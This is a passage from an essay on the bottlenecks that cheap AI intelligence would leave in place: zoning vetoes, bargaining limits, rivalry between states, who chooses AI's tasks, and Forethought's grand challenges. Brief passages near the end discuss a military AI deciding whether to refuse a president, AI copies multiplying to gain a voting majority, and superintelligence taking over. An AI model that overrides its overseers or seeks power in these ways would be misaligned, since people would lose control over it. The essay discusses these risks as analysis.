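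Teaching children to read fails all three tests. No method has won lasting acceptance, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective over a century. A school that adopts a new method has to train its teachers, change its timetable and persuade parents, and the method can fail at any of these steps.

The rules are also a reason not to call a solution "known" too soon. *To What Extent Is Intelligence the Bottleneck?*, an essay on the blog Uncaged Minds, lists education among the problems that people already know how to solve but don't, only because of inequality and institutional inertia. If Sarewitz and Nelson are right, much of that knowledge is still missing, and cheap intelligence could help people find it. It could help even more if it led to a fix that, like a vaccine, needs little cooperation and so avoids most of the politics.

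### Why cities don't build enough homes

Builders know how to put up a block of flats, and a finished flat shelters its occupants even if the city is badly run. Yet in many American cities, homes cost far more than the land and construction would if building were unrestricted. Schleicher (2013) reports in *City Unplanning* that land-use rules significantly affected prices across only three metropolitan areas in the 1970s. They have since come to do so in many more, and in the most restrictive regions they probably account for as much as half the cost of a home.

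Better building technology does little to reduce the part of housing prices caused by limits on building. If a city allows only 1,000 new flats a year, their price depends on what the 1,000 highest bidders will pay. Robots that halved construction costs would mostly enrich the owners of land with permission to build, unless the city also allowed more flats.

Conflicting interests explain part of the housing shortage. A new building brings noise, traffic and lost parking to its neighbours, while lower rents benefit people across the region. Many economists also say that homeowners want to keep prices high, but Christopher Elmendorf, of the University of California, Davis, has found only partial support for this. He told Grossmann (2026), in *Can housing policy overcome lousy folk economic thinking?*, that about 85 per cent of renters and about 55 per cent of homeowners want lower prices and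 rents in their town. The owners might well answer differently about their own homes.

Opponents can stop a building only if the rules give them a veto. In many American cities each councillor in practice decides on zoning changes in his or her own district. Suppose a city has ten districts. A district that accepts a new block of flats loses 3 points through noise and lost light, but every district, including that one, gains 1 point through lower rents. If all ten accept a block, each gains 10 points and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. But whatever the others do, a councillor who refuses saves the district 3 points and gives up only 1. All ten therefore refuse, and no district gains. Economists call this kind of coordination problem a prisoner's dilemma.

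A strong party leader could make the councillors vote for the ten blocks together. Schleicher points out that most American cities have no real competition between parties, and that the standard zoning law makes councils consider each change separately. He suggests copying the procedures Congress adopted for trade treaties, which let legislators accept or reject a whole deal.

Even a fair deal can fail if nobody can guarantee that it will be kept. A Cato Institute commentary gives the example of planners who want low-income housing on New York's Upper West Side and assure residents that other neighbourhoods will take their share later. The residents know the city can't bind itself to this, so they resist for fear of being the only ones who accept. Their suspicion is reasonable. Hills and Schleicher (2012), in *Balancing the "Zoning Budget"*, describe cities that promised more housing and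 relaxed zoning rules in some areas, but then often tightened them even more elsewhere.

People may also oppose a project they would gain from if they distrust what they hear about it. Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija (2025), in *The Folk Economics of Housing*, found that only a minority of the city and suburban residents they surveyed thought a large increase in a region's housing supply would lower prices. When told of a 10 per cent increase in new houses, about 40 per cent expected existing homes to become more expensive, 30 per cent expected them to become cheaper, and 30 per cent expected no change. By contrast, 85 per cent understood that a shortage of new cars raises the price of used ones. Their opinions about housing supply changed from one survey to the next, but they consistently blamed developers and landlords for high prices. New housing is therefore a poor technical fix by Sarewitz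 and Nelson's second rule, because people don't agree on what it does.

### What happened when California removed the veto

California has tested how much permission matters. To encourage small homes in people's gardens, the state defined how large they could be and where on the plot they could stand, required councils to approve any that met the rules, and stopped councils from charging fees or demanding below-market rents. Elmendorf says these homes went from less than 1 per cent of new housing in the state's main urban regions to between 20 and 25 per cent. This growth did not require a new kind of house. A state senator then proposed similar rules for splitting a plot and building four homes on it, but the bill failed at its first committee hearing.

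The federal government has less power over zoning than the states do. The ROAD to Housing Act took effect in July 2026. ConsumerAffairs' *Housing bill becomes law* calls it the most sweeping federal housing legislation in decades, but notes that state and local governments still set zoning and land-use rules. Elmendorf thinks the act's most interesting idea is to pay for results. Places that build less than average lose 10 per cent of one federal grant, and places that build more receive the money. The grant is small, so he sees this mainly as a precedent.

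### Could AI agents make bargaining almost free?

Cheap intelligence would make it easier to explain a proposal. Elmendorf and his colleagues showed people an animated video of less than two minutes about how someone who moves into an expensive new flat frees an older home, and whoever moves into that home frees another. The video changed beliefs and support for new housing about three times as much as political messages usually do. AI could tailor such an explanation to every street. But opponents could use AI too, and Elmendorf doesn't know whether the effect would survive a campaign that warned about developers' profits.

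AI could also help with the conflict of interests by making it easier to compensate people who lose. Some economists regard a town's power to refuse a building as a kind of property that a developer can pay the town to give up. As Schleicher describes their view, it hardly matters who holds this power as long as bargaining is easy.

Suppose a developer would earn $3 million from a block of flats after all other costs, but each of 300 neighbours would lose $4,000. The developer could compensate them all for $1.2 million and keep $1.8 million. But if lawyers and meetings cost $7,000 per neighbour, the negotiations would cost $2.1 million, so nobody would begin them. If each neighbour had an AI agent that could negotiate for $20, the negotiations would cost $6,000.

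The agents could also look for better deals than cash. One neighbour might care only about morning sunlight and another about parking, and a slightly different building might satisfy both. In *The Bypass Principle*, Drexler describes a similar process for designing software, in which AI systems hold many conversations at once, ask what each person needs, check the answers against one another and suggest workable options. The same method could work for neighbours on a street.

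The agents would still have to find out how much each neighbour would lose. Someone who would lose $4,000 has a reason to claim more. If all 300 claim slightly more than $10,000, their demands exceed the developer's $3 million, and a project that could have benefited everyone fails.

### A limit that computing power can't remove

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no set of bargaining rules can guarantee a sale every time a buyer values an item more than the seller does. Their proof assumes that each person knows what the item is worth to themselves but not to the other, that the two ranges of possible values overlap, and that any value within each range could occur. It also assumes that either person may refuse to trade and that nobody else puts in money.

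People exaggerate because it gets them a better price. The rules can reward honesty instead, but the reward is expensive. In the standard example below, the textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* shows that the buyer will report honestly only if he receives, on average, the entire gain from trade. The same is true of the seller, so together they would have to receive twice what the trade gains.

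Suppose a developer wants a neighbour to give up the right to object. The cost to the neighbour and the value to the developer are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $100,000. Let d be the amount by which the developer's value exceeds the neighbour's cost. Small differences are more common than large ones, and the probability density of d is 1 − d. If they made every worthwhile deal, the average gain would be

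∫ d(1 − d) dd from 0 to 1 = 1/6

The best possible rules produce a deal only when d is at least 1/4, so the average gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

That is about 84 per cent of 1/6. Under the rules, 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals don't happen, but these are the deals with the smallest gains.

A simple game achieves this result. Both people name a price at the same time, and if the developer's is higher, they settle halfway between the two prices. The neighbour does best by asking for two-thirds of the true cost plus $25,000, and the developer by offering two-thirds of the true value plus $8,333. If the cost is $40,000 and the value is $60,000, the neighbour asks for $51,667 and the developer offers $48,333, so there is no deal and they lose a possible gain of $20,000. If the permission were worth $70,000 to the developer, the offer would rise to $55,000 and they would settle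 at $53,333.

An AI agent with unlimited computing power could do no better for them, because the loss comes from what each side hides, and a loyal agent would help its client hide it. Still, 84 per cent is good compared with a negotiation that never starts because lawyers cost too much. The theorem gives reason to expect AI bargaining to be imperfect, but not useless. A project with 300 neighbours could do worse, since Myerson and Satterthwaite note that other economists had found a similar conflict between efficiency and voluntary participation for public goods, which everyone shares.

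Changing the conditions can remove the loss. An outsider could subsidise the bargaining, but in this example the subsidy would have to average $16,667 per pair, as much as the whole gain from making every worthwhile deal. More buyers and sellers also help. According to the textbook, the loss per person shrinks towards zero in a large market. One stubborn owner would have less power over a developer who could choose among hundreds of similar sites. AI might estimate people's true losses from their past behaviour, so that they could hide less, though few people would want a developer to know the lowest price they would accept.

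The remaining option is to remove people's right to refuse a deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention an earlier scheme in which every worthwhile deal goes ahead without a subsidy, but some participants can expect to lose by taking part. California did something similar when it took the decision about garden homes away from councils. The state gained homes that bargaining had not produced, and some neighbours had to accept a loss without compensation.

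### Going round the people who refuse

Drexler expects that AI will let people bypass many organisations that resist change, without having to persuade them. In *The Bypass Principle*, he argues that this will be easiest when outsiders care only about an organisation's inputs and outputs. A parts manufacturer may be complicated inside, but its customers mainly want good parts on time. A new company that relies heavily on AI can offer the same parts, and the old one loses its business without agreeing to change. If the suppliers and customers are also inflexible, the new company can take over their stages of production too.

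He applies the same idea to regulation. AI can design a product to meet every rule from the start, fill in the forms, and, if the work isn't tied to one place, find a country with easier rules. This would help a Californian who wants a garden home, because the council must approve a plan that meets the rules. It would help much less where councillors can refuse such a plan.

A zoning authority is also hard to replace. A better-run rival can't start issuing permits in its place, because the authority's power comes from law and owners can't move their land to another jurisdiction. People can move, and Schleicher describes how they left or avoided expensive regions such as San Francisco and Boston for cities such as Houston and Atlanta, where building was easier. Moving let them get around the restrictions, but many ended up in less productive places and lost the chance to work near others in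 their field.

The essay on Uncaged Minds is more pessimistic. Its thought experiment, which has no data to support it, is a large bureaucracy that gets a brilliant planning system and uses it to make better slides defending what it already meant to do. The essay leaves open whether new organisations built around AI would eventually beat the old ones. Drexler's argument is a good reply for companies with competitors, but a bureaucracy with a legal monopoly is more likely to survive.

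AI companies also need local consent to build data centres. Elmendorf says that governors in states as different as New York and Texas have called for a pause on new ones. He thinks ordinary neighbourhood objections can't explain this, and suspects that voters also fear higher electricity bills and AI itself.

### Rival states and a bigger pie

States can't easily bypass one another, and no higher authority can overrule one that refuses. Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that abundance could still give them less reason to fight. When total wealth is fixed, a state can gain only if another loses. If AI could make the total a thousand times larger, both could become vastly richer, and making sure the growth happened would matter more than getting 90 per cent instead of half.

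He measures benefit on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of wealth is worth the same. Suppose two equal states each hold 1 unit today, and cooperation would multiply the total by G. If they share, each ends up with G. If one of them gambles on dominance and wins, it gets 90 per cent of the total, or 1.8G. If it loses, it keeps the 1 unit it has today and misses the growth. It should gamble only if its chance of winning is above

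ln G / ln(1.8G)

This applies once the total has grown at least fivefold, since otherwise there isn't enough for the winner to take 90 per cent and the loser to keep what it had. The last column of the table shows what happens if the loser gets the other 10 per cent instead.

| Growth in the total | Chance of winning needed if the loser keeps what it has today | Chance needed if the loser gets 10% of the new total |
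|---|---|---|
| None | Not possible | 73% |
| 5-fold | 73% | 73% |
| 100-fold | 89% | 73% |
| 1,000-fold | 92% | 73% |

If a war would leave the loser with a hundredth of what it has today, the 92 per cent rises to 95. Drexler argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that no state can be nearly that sure of winning an AI race, because it can't know how fast algorithms will improve or what its rivals are hiding.

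However, growth raises the chance of winning that a state needs before it gambles only if the loser misses out on that growth. A loser that got 10 per cent of a thousandfold total would be 200 times richer than today, and a state that valued wealth logarithmically would need no more confidence to gamble than if the total were fixed. Drexler recognises this difficulty and replies that most people would care much more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million, although the logarithmic scale treats these as equal. That is plausible for personal spending, but less so for a government that compares itself with a rival.

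Such a government may want status more than wealth. It then cares about its share, which can grow only if another country's shrinks. This is Keynes's point about relative needs, applied to countries. Drexler thinks general prosperity would soften the problem, but he concedes that the desire for power over others would remain.

Fear can also start a war between states content with what they have. If wealth buys weapons, each may worry about what the other will do with its share, and the one that strikes first may have the advantage. Drexler accepts that abundance does not remove this danger. He proposes that AI could help states build defences quickly on a very large scale, and let them inspect one another for signs of an attack without exposing their other secrets. Nobody has shown that defence would keep its advantage against new weapons, which AI would also help to design.

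Some of the things states compete for don't grow with the economy. If two states claim the same city or border region, only one can have the final say over it, however rich they both become. States could divide other gains, but they would have to trust each other, because a state that pulled ahead as the economy grew might break its promise to share. Treaties and inspections could reduce that risk.

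Drexler's argument assumes that leaders face one large decision about the whole expansion. If growth instead comes a few per cent at a time, each year's dispute will still look like a fight over a nearly fixed total.

### An agreement the law may forbid

Competitors who try to hold back together can also face antitrust lawsuits. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to cooperate in slowing development so that safety measures could keep up. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed an antitrust lawsuit in California. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*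 (2026).

The companies are in a similar position to the ten councillors. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a July statement, signed by senior staff at several leading laboratories, that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. The plaintiffs accept that each company may choose to slow down alone, and object only to the companies doing so together. If the staff are right about the pressure, competition would prevent any company from taking the lawful option.

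There is good reason for suspicion of agreements between rivals under antitrust law. Rivals who agree to do less usually harm their customers, and a promise of safety could hide an ordinary cartel. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, says he too fears that AI will escape human control, but he does not want the companies to set the safety rules in private. It is for the court to decide whether the companies' public statements amount to an agreement.

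The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei foresaw the legal problem and asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements, but said the companies did not need to wait for a waiver or a new law to start work.

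## Who decides now what AI is used to solve?

Four groups decide what AI works on. Customers pay for what they want, AI companies divide up their computing power and set rules for using it, governments name missions, and foundations give grants. These groups have very different amounts of money. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, much of it to serve paying customers. US agencies have pledged just over $5 billion to the government's main programme for AI in science, and the OpenAI Foundation set out in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within a year.

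### Cancer or tutoring

In *Abundant Intelligence* (September 2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that ten gigawatts of computing power might be enough for AI to work out how to cure cancer, or to give every student on Earth a personal tutor. With only ten gigawatts to spare, the world would have to pick one. Altman wrote that "no one wants to make that choice" and proposed building more. He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, though he expected this to take years.

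At that rate, ten gigawatts would take ten weeks, so people would only have to decide whether cancer or tutoring came first. But they would also think of new uses. OpenAI now wants to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", an AI about as capable as a person at most kinds of work. If each one did as much as a full-time employee, eight billion people would need about 730 gigawatts, based on the earlier estimate of 11 million AI workers per gigawatt. That is 14 years of the factory's output. More efficient chips would shorten the wait, but some uses would still have to come later.

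Altman's two examples are both admirable, but OpenAI's next big product was Sora, an app for making and sharing short videos. In *Sora update #1*, he reported that people were making far more videos than the company had expected, often for very small audiences, and that it would have to find a way to make money from them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computing power Sora used, so it may not have delayed anything important. But OpenAI released the app, saw how much people used it, and then worked out how to charge, which shows how a company can allocate computing power without deciding whether curing cancer matters more than making videos.

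### Inside the companies

AI companies seldom publish how they divide their computing power. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, with about $2 billion going to running products for users and $5 billion to research and training. These figures are two years old, and they don't separate work on AI itself from work on problems in other sciences. Still, making better AI appears to have been the largest use of OpenAI's computing power. Altman gave a commercial reason for wanting more computing power, calling it "the literal key to increasing revenue".

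When a company uses its models for science, its own staff usually choose the problem. OpenAI decided which 4,000 mathematics problems to give its agents, and Anthropic decided to look for new enzymes. Rivalry can also influence these decisions, as it did when OpenAI decided how much to spend on the Navier–Stokes problem. The highest estimate of the proof's cost, $10 million, is 0.2 per cent of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and training in 2024. Solving a famous problem with a checkable answer is also good publicity, which may be one reason mathematics has received so much attention.

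Companies also decide what their customers may do. Soon after Sora's launch, Altman promised the owners of films and characters more control over how users could depict their property, including the power to forbid it. His goal for the app was that most users, looking back over six months, would feel that Sora had made their lives better, and he said OpenAI would change or close the service if they did not. But the app would also help anyone who truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry". Altman has written elsewhere that society should decide the broad limits within which people are free to use AI. For Sora, OpenAI set many of those limits itself and revised them after complaints from businesses that stood to lose from them.

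### The case for letting customers choose

In most cases, users alone decide what to use AI for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that about 73 per cent of consumer messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, and that about one in ten asked for tutoring or teaching. So students were already getting some of Altman's second use, tutoring, without anyone having chosen it over the first. Businesses want other things, such as the resolved support requests, finished software, reviewed contracts and answered scientific questions that OpenAI lists as examples of what its customers pay for.

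The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument for letting buyers choose in 1945. Knowledge of what people need is scattered among millions of them, and no central planner could collect it all. A clinic manager knows which form wastes the nurses' time, and can buy an AI tool to fill it in without persuading a ministry that the form is a priority. If the tool doesn't work, she can stop paying. Buyers also don't have to agree about what matters, so one can spend $20 on chemistry while another spends it on poetry.

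Falling prices also spread the benefits over time. People who could not afford a given level of AI ability last year can buy it this year, whereas a government programme might never reach them.

However, companies in a market provide what people want only if someone will pay for it. Bill Gates writes in his foundation's annual report that if the market alone decides, companies will build the best tools first for those "most able to pay for them" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI*). Giving poor people money would partly correct this, since they could then buy what they need. It would help less with things that everyone can use once they exist, such as open scientific data, because each buyer can wait for somebody else to pay.

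### When payment and need diverge

Suppose a company could develop a drug for either of two diseases. One affects 100,000 patients who can pay $50,000 each, so its drug would bring in $5 billion. The other affects 50 million patients who can pay $20 each, so its drug would bring in $1 billion. If either drug gives each patient one extra year of healthy life, the second would add 500 times as many healthy years but earn a fifth as much.

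Cheap intelligence would help the second group, but perhaps not enough. A new drug can cost $2.6 billion to develop (see the section on clinical trials). Teslo, the critic of slow trials, estimates that trials account for about 70 per cent of the cost, according to Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales*. If AI made everything except the trials free, the cost would fall to $1.82 billion. If AI also doubled the share of drugs that succeed, each approved drug would have to cover half as many failures, and the cost would fall to about $0.91 billion. The table leaves out the cost of making the drugs.

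| Development | Cost | Profit, 100,000 patients | Profit, 50 million patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | $2.6 billion | $2.4 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| Everything but trials is free | $1.82 billion | $3.18 billion | −$0.82 billion |
| Also twice as many successes | $0.91 billion | $4.09 billion | $0.09 billion |

The drug for the common disease is worth developing only in the last row, and only barely there. A company with enough staff and trial sites for one project would still choose the rare disease. Cheaper thinking makes more problems profitable to solve, but it doesn't change their ranking by profit.

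### Promising to buy a product before it exists

Governments and donors can change the order by promising to buy a product that does not exist yet. In the example above, at today's costs, a donor who added $32 to each patient's $20 would cover the missing $1.6 billion. If everything but the trials were free, $16.40 per patient would be enough. The donor pays nothing if nobody produces a drug that works.

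The promise has to be legally binding, because a company will not invest if it expects the buyer to lower the price later. Before the company invests, the buyer has a strong reason to offer a good price. Once the company has spent money on research and a factory, the buyer can offer barely more than the cost of making each dose, and the company may have to accept.

The best-known test involved vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a subsidy for poor countries. Manufacturers had to sell at no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years, and the subsidy raised the price of the early doses to $7. Each company's share of the subsidy depended on how much of the annual target of 200 million doses it promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each began by promising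 30 million doses a year, 15 per cent of the target, so each could earn $225 million in subsidy. That was enough to pay the extra $3.50 on about 64 million of the 300 million doses each would supply over the decade.

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that more than 150 million children had received the vaccines, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in the poorest countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than it did for rotavirus vaccines, which had no such commitment. Kremer was an early advocate of the idea, and a comparison of two vaccines cannot rule out other causes. GSK and Pfizer had nearly finished developing their vaccines before the scheme began, so it is better evidence that a commitment can get factories built and doses delivered than that it can lead to an invention. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières complained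 that the price was too high, and in 2020 the Serum Institute of India agreed to supply a third vaccine at $2 a dose.

If AI makes invention cheap, production and delivery will be a larger part of the problem. The pneumococcal scheme helped with both. But a donor has to describe the product well enough for a court to tell whether a company has delivered it, which is possible for a vaccine against named strains of a bacterium and much harder for better schooling. Someone still has to decide which products donors should promise to pay for.

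### The Genesis Mission

Governments can choose problems directly. The US government's programme for AI in science, the Genesis Mission, aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) launched it in November and described how to choose its goals. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 challenges in fields including manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and microchips. The president's science adviser then had 30 days to review the list and expand it with other agencies. The secretary must update it every year to reflect progress, national needs and the administration's research priorities. The order gives neither Congress nor the public a role in writing the list.

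*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that a committee within the Department of Energy drew up the list of challenges for the Genesis Mission. The department published 26 challenges in February 2026. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Washington think tank IFP, found that they came largely from existing projects at the department's 17 national laboratories. AI's strengths probably influenced the choice too. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the mission's director, Darío Gil, looks for problems with "good data scaling laws", where a model keeps improving as it gets larger and learns from more data.

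The list seems to reflect the responsibilities of the Department of Energy, which wrote it and which manages the country's nuclear weapons but not its hospitals. Going by IFP's summaries, 11 of the 26 challenges concern nuclear energy, weapons, waste, research or records, and none is mainly about treating a disease. When other agencies joined in July, the health department added childhood cancer and the causes of chronic disease, NASA added its unread space data, and the defence department added the design of weapons components. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) counts 33 challenges after the expansion.

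IFP thought even 26 challenges were too many, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project, to which the order compares the mission, had one goal. It also said a shorter list would be hard to agree on. Laboratories work on different things, so dropping challenges would favour some over others, and members of Congress might oppose a programme that did nothing for their districts. A long list gives almost everyone a reason to support the programme, but leaves less money for each problem.

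The order provided no money. The department awarded $320 million in December 2025, mostly to national laboratories, though researchers had applied for some of these grants as early as 2024. It then invited teams to propose projects and received more than 5,000 submissions, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 winners, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest award, $60 million over three years, goes to a project led by Idaho National Laboratory. The project aims to halve both the time it takes to develop a reactor and the cost of running one, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). Another 12 large projects received $159 million in October, according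 to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). They include a computer model of a fusion machine and a fivefold expansion of a database of RNA structures.

Congress can still change these priorities through the budget. According to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026), both chambers rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's new AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered about $468 million for work related to the mission. The government chooses the problems but depends on AI companies for much of what it needs to solve them, and companies have pledged $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help.

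Choosing these problems may also mean neglecting others. On the day the White House announced the $5 billion, its science adviser told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis. IFP urged the department to keep funding ideas from outside the mission, because CRISPR and AlphaFold both benefited from small, early grants that no list of challenges would have predicted.

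China's "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, covers six broad areas, from science and industry to public services and government. Its main targets are for the use of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan gives companies and local officials more freedom to find uses for AI than a list of 26 challenges would. But China could meet its targets without solving any particular problem, whereas the Idaho project must halve the cost of running a reactor to succeed.

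### Foundations

A foundation needs neither customers nor votes, so it can pay for things that markets and governments neglect. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, may become the richest foundation in the world. Entrevue estimates that the foundation's 26 per cent stake would be worth about $250 billion if the company went public at a value of around $1 trillion. The Gates Foundation and its associated assets had about $180 billion at the end of 2025.

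The OpenAI Foundation lists three priorities: life sciences and curing diseases, "AI resilience" (practical ways to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks), and support for civil society. It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience, but Newsday notes that it gave no time frame. At the current goal of $1 billion a year, spending the full amount would take 25 years.

The foundation's early grants address some of the bottlenecks that cheap intelligence would not remove, such as missing data. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, argue on the foundation's behalf that no single institution has enough reason to pay for some of the most valuable medical data. The programme began with more than $125 million in grants. One of the smallest, $500,000, helps the nonprofit 1Day Sooner buy the records of bankrupt biotechnology companies, an idea that Teslo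 proposed. The records, which would otherwise stay secret, show how the companies dealt with regulators and what went wrong. The foundation's largest gift by September, $100 million, went to a coalition that helps people get treatment for hepatitis C, for which effective drugs already exist.

The OpenAI Foundation sometimes lets recipients choose how to use its money. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million in unrestricted grants for 163 American nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each, with no requirement to use OpenAI's products. The Gates Foundation has been more specific about its $1 billion over two years, with 40 per cent each for education and health, and 10 per cent each for farming and for basics such as data in neglected languages.

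Donors can also follow their own interests. Exame's *Altman, Zuckerberg e Bezos* (2026) summarises a report in the journal *Nature* on technology billionaires who pay for medical research, including Altman, who put about $180 million into a company that studies ageing. Experts told the journal that such donors may favour subjects that matter to them personally over the needs of the wider population. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford University, pointed out that foundations do not answer to the public as government agencies do. A patient whose disease a foundation ignores cannot vote it out like a government or stop buying from it like a company. The OpenAI Foundation has a further difficulty, because most of its wealth depends on the success of the company it controls.

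Foundations are also too small to replace governments. The Korea Times' *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality, pledges $1 bil. for access* (2026) reports that Mark Suzman, who runs the Gates Foundation, will keep pressing Congress and the Trump administration to lead on foreign aid, which the United States has cut. The foundation had projected that child deaths would rise in 2025 for the first time this century.

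## Which choices would remain, and which of them could wait?

Customers, companies, governments and foundations can choose only what is possible. If AI makes far more things possible, their choice of goals will matter more, and some choices will be permanent. People could leave many of these decisions to successors with better advice, but would have to make a few early.

If a poor town's only bridge is about to collapse, left and right will both vote to repair it without first having to decide what makes a good life. If the town became rich enough to rebuild itself completely, the two sides would have to decide what kind of town they wanted, and they might disagree.

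Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies similar reasoning to moral theories. Hedonists think a person's wellbeing depends only on good and bad experiences, while other philosophers think it depends on getting what you want. Both now favour curing diseases, because illness causes pain and stops people doing what they want. With technology that could redesign minds, a hedonist might aim for unbroken bliss in which people hardly want anything, which the other philosophers might consider a poor life. The essay compares moral views to people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. If their paths differ by 10 degrees, they are less than two metres apart after ten metres, but more than 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

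### Five kinds of choice

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls a development a "grand challenge" if how people handle it will strongly affect how well present and future lives go. Examples include new weapons, seizures of power, claims to outer space and the treatment of digital minds. Most of the choices these challenges raise are about what to do first, who benefits, what not to build, what must stay under human control, or what nobody can undo.

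The order in which technologies arrive matters most when one protects people from another. Cheaper gene synthesis would help researchers but also make it easier to engineer a deadly virus. The Forethought paper recommends early investment in germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, protective equipment and systems for spotting new pathogens. If these arrive two years after the dangerous technique, everyone is exposed for those two years, even though the world ends up with the same technologies as if the protections had come first.

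Governments would still have to decide whether to redistribute some of the gains from abundance. The paper expects a century's worth of technological progress to more than double average incomes, and robots could add much more. But if machines do most of the work, most income will go to the owners of capital and land. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the workers' share of income falls from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. Both groups are richer, but workers' total income rises by two-thirds while the owners' rises more than 22-fold.

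Countries might agree not to build armed drones the size of insects. By the paper's estimate, one drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar, so a government could perhaps build them in secret. A swarm is also currently much cheaper to build than to defend against. A country that gave up such weapons would want a way to check that its rivals had done the same.

Control of armies and police is the clearest example of what people may want to keep in human hands. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides, whereas AI could be built to obey. A military AI might be instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president might then order something that may be unconstitutional. Its developers need to decide before such a crisis what the AI should do, including how sure it must be before it refuses,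 because afterwards the president may control the AI.

Settling other star systems might be impossible to undo. The Forethought paper puts the number of galaxies that probes could reach at about 10 billion. The energy needed to bring a mass m close to the speed of light, c, is

(γ − 1)mc²

where γ is about 7.1 at 99 per cent of light speed. That comes to 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules for a one-kilogram probe, so sending one to every reachable galaxy would take at least 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules. The Sun gives off that much in about 14 seconds. The paper also suggests that a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrived first might keep it for good. All this concerns machines that nobody can yet build, but physics does not rule them out.

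This is an example of lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes very hard to change once established. It could also happen on Earth. A regime's human supporters grow old and change their minds, but the regime could keep copying loyal AI officials unchanged for centuries. Two countries could have machines enforce a treaty forever, even if both came to regret it.

Digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own, raise several of these choices at once. Nobody knows which systems, if any, are conscious. If some are, treating them all as property could be an enormous moral disaster. Giving every copy a vote could also be disastrous. In a country with 10 million human voters, an AI that started with 1,000 copies and doubled them every month would have a majority after 14 months. Companies have reasons to mislead people in both directions, since customers like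 AI that seems to have feelings, while owners would find it convenient if AI denied having any.

### What people would still want

Most of these choices are about how to treat other people or other beings, but individuals would also have to decide what to do with their own lives. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, recommends the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) on how life could have meaning once survival, work and progress no longer need human effort.

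Machines could completely satisfy a want like hunger, since a hungry person may not care who grows the food. But they can't satisfy a want that includes doing the thing oneself. A climber who wants to reach a summit on foot gains nothing from a helicopter. Part of Bostrom's answer is that people can give themselves purposes, as players do when they accept the rules of a game. They could also keep enjoying experiences and one another's company, which don't have to be useful.

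Some wants would still bring people into conflict. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. Keynes called this kind of want a relative need. If the rival wants the same thing, no number of galaxies would satisfy both.

### A test for what can wait

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in every field. One could argue that making it safe is the only task that matters now, because if it turned against people, it would take over and the other choices would be irrelevant. If it did what people want, they could ask it to help with those choices.

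*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this argument for some problems. There is little point in searching for drug candidates by hand if AI will soon do it far faster. Technology for reshaping people's preferences will probably come late, so most of the work on it can wait too. But the paper gives three reasons why some work cannot:

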